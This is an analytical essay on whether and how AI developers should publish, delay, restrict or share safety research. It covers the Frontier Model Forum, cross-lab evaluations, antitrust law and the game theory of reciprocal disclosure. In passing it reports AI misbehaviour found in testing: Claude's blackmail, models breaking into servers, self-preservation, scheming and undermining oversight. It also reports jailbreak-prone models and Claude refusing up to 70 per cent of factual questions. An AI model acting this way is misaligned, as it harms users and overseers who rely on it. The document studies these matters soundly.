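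### What would measure crowding out and risk compensation

To estimate crowding out, researchers would need to know what competitors spend on particular safety problems before and after a major publication. Anthropic's first paper on Constitutional Classifiers, in January 2025, would be a good test. Suppose a competitor had 20 people working on jailbreaks before the paper and 14 a year later, while its team studying loss of control went from 20 to 19. The second team gives a rough idea of what would have happened without the paper, so the paper might account for about five of the six people the jailbreak team lost. If those five moved to another safety problem, that isn't crowding out, because the company has changed its priorities without cutting its safety effort.

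Such comparisons can mislead. A company that reduces its team after reading the paper may have done so because the problem is solved, or it may have already planned the cut. Data from many companies and several publications would help. A publisher could also give a new tool to some randomly chosen smaller developers a few months before others, and compare the two groups' spending and safety results during those months. There are too few leading developers for this to work well with them, and a direct competitor might not agree to take part.

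Measuring risk compensation requires different evidence. Useful records would include how long a developer tests each model, what level of risk it accepts before release, and whether either changes after it adopts a new safeguard. Outside testers could measure the safeguard's direct improvement by running the same model with and without it. The difference between that improvement and the change in the developer's overall safety record would show how much of the improvement the developer's reactions had offset, as long as the testers could separate those reactions from the effects of its models becoming more capable.

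Little of the information needed to judge whether sharing lowers total risk is public. Outsiders don't know, for example, which methods made DeepSeek's V4 Pro safer between April and August, what the company spent on safety in those months, or whether the better results led it to release anything sooner.

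## Deciding which results to publish, delay or restrict

When a developer decides whether to publish a result, it doesn't know how its competitors will react. Besides publishing everything or nothing, it can leave out the details, wait a few months, or show the work only to certain people.

| Form of release | What a competitor learns | What it still has to find or make |
|---|---|---|
| Full release, with code and data | The method, the evidence for it and much of the engineering | Its own version, fitted to its own products |
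| Full release after a delay | The same, but later | The same |
| Findings without methods | That a problem or a solution exists, and roughly how large or effective it is | The method |
| Tools without data | How to run a test or train a safeguard | The test questions or training examples |
| Disclosure to named recipients | Nothing, unless it is a recipient or somebody leaks the result | Everything |
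| No release | Nothing, apart from what it can infer from the product or learn from former staff | Everything |

Announcing a result without explaining the method still helps competitors. If a developer says only that a new safeguard stops nearly all jailbreaks, its competitors learn that the problem can be solved, so they can look for a solution with less risk of wasting their money.

A delay holds a competitor back only until it finds the result for itself. If the developer waits six months and the competitor would need four to rediscover the method, the delay gains the developer four months. Four months is a lot for a developer with a lead of three to eight months, but other developers' models also go without the method during that time.

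Different parts of a publication help different readers. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that readers gain most from a result when they are skilled enough to use it but not to have discovered it, a range they call the "Goldilocks zone". An original insight helps strong research teams most. Code matters more to weaker teams, since strong ones can write their own from the paper, and trained weights matter most to people who can't afford to train a model. Publishing a paper without its code should therefore do little to slow the leading Chinese developers. It mostly inconveniences small companies, academics and unskilled attackers.

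### Attackers and defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe, who are mainly concerned with misuse, ask whether publishing a result helps people who want to cause harm more than people who want to prevent it. Attackers gain little if they would have found the result anyway, or if they lack the skills and equipment to use it. Defenders gain a lot if they didn't know about the problem, many of them will work on it, and an effective fix exists that is easy to distribute.

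Software flaws often meet the conditions for publication. The software's maker can usually write a fix within weeks and send it to users over the internet, so researchers tell the maker first and the public later. Other fields lack this remedy. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete protection was to stop using master keys. The case for publication is even weaker in nuclear engineering, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone protect themselves from nuclear weapons.

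AI research often exposes weaknesses in social life, which are harder to fix than software. Criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a voice they recognise. Automatic detection has limits too. University of Washington researchers built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and found that articles that passed through a detector's filter were harder to detect than unfiltered ones. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research helps misuse more than protection in a significant fraction of cases, and that this happens more often than in computer security.

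By the same criteria, publishing safety methods should be easier to justify than publishing the text generators and voice imitators in their examples. A developer can install a published classifier on its own servers and protect every user of its chatbot at once. But attackers can also use the paper to learn what they have to get past.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject researchers' frequent argument that holding back a result achieves nothing because somebody else will publish it soon. They object that everyone can make this argument at once, and think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a good way to set a norm that others might follow. But a company acting alone, with no influence over the others, still has to consider that withholding a result may delay its publication by only a few weeks.

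OpenAI's language model GPT-2 is the best-known test of partial release. In February 2019 the company held back the trained weights of the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews, then released them in stages. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published their own version to show that withholding the weights was futile. Their work showed only that capable outsiders could rebuild the model once they had the research, which far fewer people could have come up with themselves.

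### Four areas of joint research

Bucknall and colleagues offer the most detailed comparison of which kinds of safety research rivals could share. They consider two risks besides spreading capabilities and helping a particular rival. Joint work might expose sensitive information about another technology, for example if researchers had to describe a country's digital infrastructure to estimate how well AI could attack it. It might also let a partner cause harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

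They rate each risk for four areas of research:

- Verification means checking claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model.
- Protocols are written procedures and best practices, including companies' safety frameworks and common definitions of an AI incident.
- Infrastructure means the hardware and software that researchers use for safety work.
- Evaluations are methods for testing what a model can do and how safe it is.

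| Area | Advancing the frontier | Helping a rival differentially | Exposing sensitive information | Enabling harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Minimal/moderate |

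Protocols have the lowest ratings because they mostly record what every party already knows, and parties can agree on them without access to each other's AI systems. Governments can still shape standards to favour their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues say Chinese actors have done this with some telecommunications standards, but consider it the exception.

Verification is also relatively easy to share, since it confirms a claim without improving the system. The parties can agree in advance on what to check. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Sharing is harder when verification involves hardware. Inspectors counting chips in a data centre would also see the owner's security measures, and a country that helped design the checking equipment might build in a way to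 fake its own compliance. Developing the equipment in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws would reduce that risk.

Infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A partner could use computing power meant for safety experiments to train a dangerous system, although the other partners might notice if they all shared the machines.

The main difficulty with evaluations is elicitation, or getting a model to perform at its best. Techniques testers use for this can also improve the model in ordinary use. Researchers found that telling language models to "think step by step" made them much better at many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some reasoning models. A test for a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a score to aim for. Tests for bias or false statements carry much less of this risk.

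These ratings are expert judgements, and the differences between them are small. No area is rated above "moderate" on any risk, and Bucknall and colleagues don't suggest avoiding infrastructure or evaluations. They also chose not to investigate the benefits of each area, so the table can't show which research is most worth sharing. Protocols are safe to share partly because they contain little that is new, which is also why sharing them may improve the safety of a rival's models less than sharing a good test would.

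The ratings also apply to joint work rather than publication. Publishing carries less risk of sabotage than joint work, but a paper reaches every rival, not just the chosen partner. The four areas leave out training methods such as RLHF, whose spillovers were much larger than those of most tests.

### What government institutes could share

Thurnherr sorts information by how sensitive it is. Her proposal concerns what the British and American government institutes, UK AISI and the body now called CAISI, should share with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in 2024. She asks whether sharing would build trust, agreement or expertise among the partners, whether the information contains companies' secrets, and whether it could advance capabilities or threaten national security if it leaked. The answers give three categories:

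- "No brainers", which the institutes should share by default: lessons about running an institute, standards for testing and risk management, definitions of incidents, and testing software such as Inspect.
- The "gray area", which they should decide case by case: early research results, risk forecasts, detailed testing methods, and test results for models that are already on the market.
- "High trust" information, which they should keep from the network for now but might give to a close ally: test results and access for unreleased models, companies' technical secrets, and detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies.

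The institutes have selfish reasons to share. If the partners adopt similar standards, AI companies face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules. The institutes can also divide up the research. Thurnherr warns against taking that too far, since several teams should sometimes check the same result, and an agenda that many institutes have adopted is hard to correct.

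The need for companies' cooperation also limits what an institute can disclose. Developers may stop sharing information if the institute passes on their secrets, unless the law requires them to share it. This is partly why pre-release test results move from "high trust" to the "gray area" once the model is on sale.

The two proposals agree that testing software is safer to share than detailed elicitation techniques. Bucknall and colleagues rate infrastructure as riskier overall, but they exempt programs like Inspect from their concern about sensitive information. Thurnherr is one of Bucknall's co-authors, so this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent groups. Both proposals suggest that "evaluations" is too broad a category for a publication policy, because it includes both rules about which models to test and instructions for eliciting dangerous abilities.

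### Developers' policies

OpenAI separated safety research from other research in its 2018 Charter. The company expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing while "increasing the importance of sharing safety, policy, and standards research". The Charter has no rule for research that fits both categories, such as RLHF.

By 2023, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever was calling the company's earlier openness "wrong", according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. He argued that it makes no sense to give away something that could become extremely powerful, but said the company still shared information with academic and research institutions to help develop safeguards.

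The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but the company's newer statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), contains no promise to publish safety research. In it, Altman promises to explain when and why the principles change. He also calls the fear about GPT-2 "misplaced" in retrospect, but says it led to OpenAI's strategy of releasing systems step by step.

In November 2026 OpenAI released information about its capabilities to promote safety. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures on the company's progress in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in an essay calling for industry-wide limits. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous* (2026) quotes Sam Altman as hoping that this transparency would help developers agree on such limits. Competitors also learn more from the figures about how far OpenAI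 has got, and in the race models this knowledge can make them either more or less careful.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, announced a policy of "nondisclosed-by-default" research in *2018 update our new research directions* (2018). Such research stays internal unless somebody decides to release it. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) applies the policy to its "research overall", with no exemption for safety work. Unlike a company, MIRI had no product to protect. It was trying to clear up basic confusions about AI, and basic findings are also the kind most likely to inspire new designs, as the study of induction heads did.

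Google's restrictions appear to be mainly commercial. In 2023 the company reportedly decided to publish AI papers only after it had a chance to use the findings in its products, partly because it suspected that its papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT. Two years later the *Financial Times* reported tighter rules at Google DeepMind. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reports that the lab placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. According to Joshua Berkowitz's *Shifting tides Google DeepMind reportedly slows research publications to sharpen competitive edge*, Google DeepMind responds that the process tells researchers early on what they can publish, and that the lab still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

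DeepMind's embargo depends on a paper's strategic value, not on whether it concerns safety. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to former researchers, the company also held back work that made its own models look weak and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Research on a model's weaknesses is often safety research. Google does publish a lot of safety research. Its *AI responsibility update* (2025) counted more than 300 papers on responsibility and safety, but that total doesn't show which papers the company held back.

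Anthropic and OpenAI have recently been negotiating over what outsiders may publish about their models. In September 2026 both companies endorsed editorial independence for evaluators who work inside their offices. Yet in early October they were still seeking strict control over those evaluators' reports, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic told Reuters that its previous evaluators could decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information, not to approve the whole text. It may not be possible to fully separate safety findings from company secrets, because the details that explain why a model is risky can also show how the company built it.

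### The case against restriction

Restricting a result leaves fewer people to find its mistakes, as outside testers did with Anthropic's first classifiers. Outside experts who need a company's permission are a poor substitute for open criticism. When METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, they received a more complete set of records only on their third visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings but told Reuters that fear of discouraging other companies from inviting evaluators had influenced how they wrote and edited the report.

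Small developers lose more from restriction than large ones, since they can't afford to repeat the research. Astroware could build HaloGuard because Anthropic had published its approach. If Anthropic had shown the work only to other leading developers, only the companies with the largest safety teams would have had the method. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the head of a start-up raises the same worry about research in general.

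The chance of independent rediscovery weakens the case for restricting a result most when many teams are working on the same problem. A leading Chinese developer whose chatbot is being jailbroken will probably think of using a second model to screen prompts, but is less likely to stumble on an unusual finding about how language models work. A company can expect surprising results to stay secret longer than obvious next steps, though it will often misjudge which of its results are surprising.

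The most awkward objection is that companies can use "safety" as a respectable excuse for protecting their profits. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, says that many of the companies' safety concerns are sincere. But he also thinks that cheap open-weight models threaten their business, which gives them a commercial motive for supporting stricter rules. Companies that withhold research on safety grounds invite the same doubt about their motives. A company could reduce that doubt by letting an independent body read the withheld work and confirm the reason, and by setting a date to reconsider the decision. Readers should be especially skeptical when a company cites safety but the results it withholds are merely embarrassing.

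These objections suggest that developers should restrict safety research only in exceptional cases, when a specific harm justifies it. They don't show that developers should publish everything. Competent critics need the details to scrutinize a result, but they can sometimes review them before the public does. Small companies need working safeguards more than instructions for attacking a model.

### A test that reveals a dangerous ability

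Suppose a developer finds that its new model can help with a dangerous task, but only when testers prompt it in an unusual way, which is why ordinary tests missed it. The new test could reveal the same ability in other models, but it is also dangerous because it includes the instructions for bringing that ability out.

Full release would let every developer check its models, but it would also let attackers try the technique on open-weight models. Waiting three months would give companies time to block the technique on the models they run themselves, but downloaded copies would remain just as vulnerable. Releasing the testing software without the prompts would be harmless but not very useful, since the test depends on them. If the developer kept everything secret, other companies would go on trusting tests that don't work.

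The developer's best choice is probably to publish the finding in general terms, saying that ordinary tests can miss this kind of ability, and to give the full method to UK AISI and CAISI. Thurnherr would put detailed methods like this in the gray area, so the developer and the institutes would need to agree on who else could see them. The public statement would encourage some attackers to search for the technique, but it would also warn every developer to test more thoroughly.

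That leaves a gap if the most exposed models are Chinese ones with open weights and their developers aren't among the recipients. An institute can download those models, run the test and tell each developer whether its model has the ability, without revealing the technique. Withholding the technique matters even more if the unusual prompt also makes models better at ordinary work, because sharing it would then improve a competitor's product. But the developer can't easily check a fix on its own and has to ask the institute to retest the model.

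If attackers start using a technique that a developer has withheld, the developer should publish the full method along with any defence it has, because secrecy then mainly hinders the people trying to stop the attacks.

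## Information sharing among a limited group of developers

A developer that doesn't want to publish a result can still show it to a few other companies and ask for something in return. These companies form what economists call a club, a group whose members share something valuable and can keep everyone else from using it. They can therefore exclude a company that takes without contributing, which isn't possible when a result is published.

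Suppose three developers can each produce a different safety method for $10 million, and each method is worth $8 million to every developer that uses it. If all three publish, each pays $10 million and gets methods worth $24 million, a gain of $14 million. But a developer that stops paying while the other two continue gets methods worth $16 million without spending anything. All three have the same incentive to stop, and if they all act on it, nobody develops any methods. In a club that shares only with contributors, a developer that doesn't contribute receives no methods from the others, so it does better to contribute.

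Sharing safety research only within a group of developers does not make outsiders' models safer. If an outside developer's models are easy to jailbreak, they stay that way, and the group's members may suffer the consequences along with everyone else. Limited sharing therefore makes most sense when the members build most of the dangerous systems, or when publishing the information would do harm, as with a jailbreak that nobody has fixed yet.

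Developers share safety methods partly because a rival's failure could hurt them. Expelling a member makes its failure more likely, so expulsion also puts the remaining members at risk. The threat of expulsion is more believable when the group also shares something of commercial value, because the remaining members then lose less by carrying it out.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The best-known club of AI developers is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta are also members. In March 2025 all six signed an agreement to share information about the risks of the most advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three kinds of information that the agreement covers:

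- Vulnerabilities are flaws that let people get around a model's safeguards, such as jailbreaks or tampered training data.
- Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, including information about who is behind them.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in weapons development, cyberattacks or acting without human control.

The agreement also limits recipients to nine uses of the information, such as improving safeguards, designing tests and planning for incidents, all of which must serve safety or security. A company could use a rival's collection of jailbreaks to train its own model to resist them, but not to make the model better at programming. This restriction directly addresses capability spillover, but it would be hard to enforce because engineers who move to another project can't forget the useful things they have learned.

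Nothing in the forum's account requires members to contribute. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), the forum's director told Congress that all the members had joined a "voluntary" agreement, the full text of which isn't public. In the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, one participant couldn't tell how the forum would enforce the agreement, if at all. As far as outsiders can see, the forum excludes non-members but has no formal way to exclude a member that receives information without sharing any. The six companies deal with each other regularly, so the risk of embarrassment may partly make up for the lack of a rule.

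The Frontier Model Forum's members have shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, according to its February 2026 *Progress Update*. The forum has also used shared information to write guidance and build test sets for prompts that could serve either legitimate or dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. It reports that this sharing has made members' models safer, but gives no figures and names no model that improved. Because members fund the forum, the claim needs outside confirmation.

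A company can share things through a closed channel that it would never publish. The same online discussion suggests that a company's lawyers and press office may be more willing to show worrying research to rivals than to the public. Public disclosure can bring hostile press, as it did for Anthropic over Claude's blackmail in tests. A closed channel can also support publication. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes how the forum helped notify researchers at other member companies about several jailbreaks that Anthropic published.

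The forum's main weakness as a safety measure is its limited membership. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which all got failing grades from the Future of Life Institute, are not members. The forum plans to try sharing information with other leading developers, but hasn't said whether they would have to give anything in return.

### How airlines pool safety data

The forum cites aviation as an industry with useful lessons. In the United States, airlines send flight data and their employees' voluntary safety reports to Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing, a programme the Federal Aviation Administration started in 2007. MITRE, a non-profit, runs the database, removes details that identify the airline or crew, and looks for hazards that a single airline might not have enough flights to notice. In return, an airline can compare its record, such as how often its aircraft approach a runway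 too fast, with the average for the others, without seeing any one competitor's figures.

AI developers could fairly easily copy the last part, which shows contributors how they compare with other members. A member that contributed its jailbreaks might learn that those in the shared collection work on its model 30 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 12 per cent for the other members' models. That would give it a reason to contribute and to make its model more resistant to jailbreaks.

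Anonymity would be harder than in aviation, where dozens of airlines fly the same types of aircraft and a report about a faulty sensor doesn't reveal much about who sent it. Each of the forum's six members has its own models, and a conversation with a chatbot often shows which company made it. A member that feared embarrassment would have to trust the other five, or let the forum's staff rewrite its reports before anyone else read them.

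### Sharing information about distillation

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to share information about distillation that violates their terms of service. The article, also published by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, compares this to security companies sharing details of attacks. If one developer finds a group of fraudulent accounts, the others can look for the same group among their own customers. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Anthropic, Google and the forum declined to comment.

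This exchange protects the members' revenue as well as the public. US officials estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit, according to an anonymous source familiar with their findings. On safety, Meserole told Congress that distillation copies a model's abilities without its safeguards, and that anyone can misuse the copy once its developer releases it openly. But a developer would want to stop a competitor from copying its product even if the copy were safe. Chinese state media took the exchange as a sign of American "anxiety" about China's progress, according to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026).

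The mixture of motives may help keep the group together. Each member benefits directly from what the others report, so members need little persuasion to take part and would be worse off if they lost access. For the same reason, the exchange is little evidence of how willing these companies are to share safety research that earns them nothing.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Both published their findings on 27 August, Anthropic in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) and OpenAI (2025) in a parallel report.

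| | Anthropic's tests of OpenAI | OpenAI's tests of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Access | The public service for software developers, with some safety filters relaxed | The same |
| Subjects | Helping with misuse, flattering users, self-preservation, whistleblowing, undermining oversight | Obeying the right instructions, resisting jailbreaks, making things up, scheming |
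| Strongest result | o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better on most tests | Claude was best at following the developer's instructions when a user's conflicted with them |
| Weakest result | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests | Claude resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, and refused up to 70 per cent of factual questions |

Anthropic did much of its testing with an automated auditor, a version of Claude that invented situations and played the user. Another copy of Claude scored the results without being told which model it was judging. In most of the misuse cases, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 helped after a simple direct request, even with planning an attack on a sporting event. These tests left out safeguards that OpenAI adds to its products, so the results don't show what a ChatGPT user could have obtained.

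Neither company claimed that its comparison was precise. OpenAI had developed some of its prompts by attacking its own models, which probably made them easier for Claude. OpenAI could also read and quote Claude's reasoning, while Anthropic couldn't use any test that relied on a model's private reasoning. The most believable results are those in which one company rated the other's models favorably, such as Anthropic's high marks for o3.

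In this exercise, Anthropic and OpenAI each let a rival look for faults in its models. They exchanged results before publication to catch misunderstandings, and released their reports on the same day so that neither had to face criticism alone. Bowman and colleagues report that Anthropic learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's findings. OpenAI valued having its models tested in unusual situations that it had not prioritised itself.

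OpenAI and Anthropic didn't need much trust to test the safety of each other's models. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools earlier that August, accusing OpenAI of using Claude to help build new GPT models. The companies still published their reports. The exchange revealed few technical secrets because the models were already public and each company ran its own tests. The arrangement was reciprocal, but outsiders could also read the results, which limited groups usually keep to themselves.

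OpenAI released GPT-5 before the reports came out, which limited the exercise's value because some of the findings were already out of date when published. Both companies called the exercise a pilot, and OpenAI thought more standardized testing software would make further rounds easier. Testing unreleased models would be more useful, but it would also give a competitor information about upcoming releases.

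### The collaboration disclosed in September 2026

On 15 September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told reporters that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that he cited the airline industry as a precedent, and that the other two companies didn't respond to requests for comment. He gave no details of the work, according to the Greek technology site Infocom. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* adds that the talks seemed to be about cooperating on safety, not a broader agreement to slow development.

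Little has become public since about what the three companies exchange in private. In late November OpenAI called on other developers to publish pretraining figures like its own, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI #196*, so it had given its information away before getting anything back. *AI #197*, by the same blogger, reports that the three companies also joined Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Microsoft and Oracle in urging a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Neither step shows what the three share with each other, or whether a company that contributed nothing would have to leave.

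### What competition law allows

The Sherman Act, a US competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement between competitors to produce less is a classic example. A developer may delay its own model for as long as it likes, but several developers who agree to delay their models together could break this law.

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares safety exchanges with the sharing of information about cyberattacks, which the two federal competition agencies addressed in 2014. They considered it unlikely to cause legal problems if companies stuck to technical matters and left out prices, costs and business plans. Applied to AI, the analysis suggests roughly this order of risk:

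| What competitors do | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Share jailbreaks, signs of an attack, incident reports or defences | Low, if they leave out commercial plans |
| Test models together | Usually low, if the arrangement is reasonably necessary for safety |
| Discuss models' capabilities, spending on training or release dates | Higher, because this reveals strategy and could help them coordinate |
| Agree to delay models or slow research | Highest, because it could count as restricting output |

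The Frontier Model Forum's "capabilities of concern" do not fit neatly into any one of these rows. A member that warns the others that its new model can break into well-defended networks gives them safety information and also reveals how strong the model is.

In his 12 September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the government consider an exemption for safety cooperation. Three days later Lehane said that OpenAI saw no need for one. They disagreed less than the headlines suggested, because Lehane was talking about the three companies' current work, much of which may belong in the low-risk rows, while Amodei also wanted the industry to slow down together. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat such a slowdown as an agreement to restrict output, and that existing law on joint research offers only partial protection. By October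 AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

Officials were unenthusiastic. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Most of the competition experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought that guidance from the agencies would help. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a specific plan.

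One of the experts pointed to a 1978 Supreme Court case that makes a safety defence harder. The court rejected a rule that stopped members of an engineers' society from competing on price. The society had argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court wouldn't accept that competition itself was the danger. Developers that agreed to slow down would make a similar argument.

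Guidance tells companies what the agencies intend to do, but states and private parties can still sue. A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would give companies more certainty, but only for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data from American models. Most of that sharing may already be lawful, but people familiar with the distillation exchange told Bloomberg that doubt about the rules was limiting what the companies shared. The bill, as reported, covers sharing information and wouldn't permit a joint slowdown.

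A club's power to exclude firms can create legal problems. Mondaq advises companies to consider how their arrangements affect firms left outside. A published rule removing any member that contributes nothing for a year would be easier to defend than a private decision by five large companies to exclude a sixth.

### Could the leaders use safety to protect their lead?

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, objects that the leading companies' calls for stricter safety could help them stay ahead. Infocom reports his concern that they would set the rules and standards for everyone else. A company with thousands of staff might welcome an expensive test that a smaller competitor could barely afford. Ferguson called this "moat digging". Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the request for an exemption "a ruse".

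One reply is that the danger is real even if the companies' motives are mixed. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, thinks their motives need careful reading, but that recent security incidents show why the companies should act more responsibly. Another reply is that exchanging information imposes nothing on outsiders. If Google warns Anthropic about a jailbreak, Cohere is no worse off than before, and the forum publishes much of its general guidance for anyone to use.

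That second reply is weaker if governments turn the club's practices into law. Suppose a new rule requires every model to withstand a certain range of jailbreaks. Members would already have a shared collection to train against, while Cohere would have to build its own. Letting Cohere join would solve this, but a strict rule of equal exchange would keep it out because a small developer has less to contribute. The club could instead ask each member to share whatever it finds, however little that is. Larger members would then have to accept some free riding by small companies in return for those companies' models being safer.

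## Reciprocal disclosure between developers in rival countries

A developer that publishes a safety method can't take it back if a foreign competitor publishes nothing in return. It can threaten to stop publishing, but that would also punish small companies, academics and its own allies. Reciprocal disclosure, in which each party's sharing depends on the other's, therefore has to cover things that a developer can still withhold after its papers are public:

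- Early access: partners could receive a new safeguard two months before everyone else.
- Data: developers often keep test questions, training examples and collections of jailbreaks private even when they publish the method.
- Engineering help: the people who built a safeguard can explain why their first three attempts failed, which is mostly tacit knowledge.
- Joint tests: either side can refuse to take part in the next one.
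- Incident details: a public statement may admit that a model broke into a company's servers, while the logs show how it did so.

Reciprocal disclosure works better with information that goes out of date quickly, because a developer that stops receiving it is soon worse off. For example, knowing last spring's jailbreaks gives a developer little help in defending against this month's attacks. Help building a classifier is less suitable, because the developer keeps the classifier and has less to lose if the exchange ends.

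### When repeated exchange holds

Suppose two developers exchange test data every month. Each loses c by sharing its data, perhaps because this helps the other compete, and gains b from the other's data. If both share, each gains b − c a month. A developer that takes the data and sends nothing gains the full b once, and then its partner stops sharing for good.

The choice depends on the weight, w, that a developer gives to the next round compared with the current one. The weight is lower if the developer is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. Sharing month after month is worth

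$$(b-c) + w(b-c) + w^2(b-c) + \dots = \frac{b-c}{1-w}$$

Sharing is at least as good as cheating when this total is at least b, which simplifies to

$$w \ge \frac{c}{b}$$

If c is 1 and b is 3, the weight must be at least 1/3. Two patient developers that think the exchange has a 50 per cent chance of surviving each month have a weight of 0.5, which is above 1/3, so they would keep sharing.

Cheating can be hard to notice. A developer could send its dullest test questions and keep the revealing ones, and its partner might need months to realise. If cheating goes unnoticed for k rounds, the cheat collects b in each of them, and the condition becomes

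$$w^k \ge \frac{c}{b}$$

If cheating goes unnoticed for three rounds, w³ must be at least 1/3, so the weight w must be at least about 0.69. If it goes unnoticed for twelve, w must be at least about 0.91. The developers with a weight of 0.5 would now cheat, although they gain and lose as much from sharing as before. Spending on detecting cheats can therefore save an exchange that would otherwise collapse.

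Rival developers can also discourage cheating by exchanging material in small steps. Suppose each has ten sets of test data. If they swap all ten at once, there is no next round, and each does better by sending nothing. If they swap one set a month, a developer that cheats gains one set without sending one back and loses access to the rest. They still need new material to exchange, because neither has a reason to be honest about the last set, and expecting to be cheated at the end can lead them to cheat earlier. Safety research should keep producing new material as long as models keep changing.

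Both sides have to meet the condition, which is harder when one is ahead. If a leading American developer learns little from its Chinese partner, b might be only 1.2 for the American company and 3 for the Chinese one. The American company then needs a weight of at least 0.83, while its partner needs only 0.33, so the American company is more likely to stop disclosing.

Honest mistakes are another problem, because a delayed shipment of data looks like cheating. The two sides could agree to suspend the exchange for one month after a missed delivery and then resume. The exchange survives mistakes better under that rule, but cheating carries a smaller penalty, so the weight must be at least 1/2 when c is 1 and b is 3.

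Sharing some safety information benefits the sender on balance, because it makes a dangerous rival safer. The United States asked for nothing in return when it described the locks on its nuclear weapons to the Soviet Union. Asking for disclosure in return works poorly for such information, because the recipient knows that the sender has its own reasons to keep sharing.

### What could count as matching

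Two developers can swap collections of jailbreaks without asking how much either spends on safety. But much of the complaint about free riding concerns unequal investment, so critics will want some measure of effort. Each of the obvious measures has weaknesses:

| Measure | How a partner could check it | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety reports per release | Compare the reports with a list of releases | Publish thin reports, or test one version and release many |
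| Outside tests | Ask the tester about its payment, access and freedom to publish | Hire a lenient tester, or submit a safer version than customers get |
| Published methods | Have independent researchers try to reproduce them | Split one result into several papers, or publish only what is useless to others |
| Safety staff | Let an auditor see job descriptions and payroll | Rename the people who work on product quality |
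| Computing power | Let an auditor see data-centre records | Label ordinary training as safety work |

Definitions can matter as much as the checks. For example, the partners would have to agree on whether to count every size and version of a model separately, as SemiAnalysis did.

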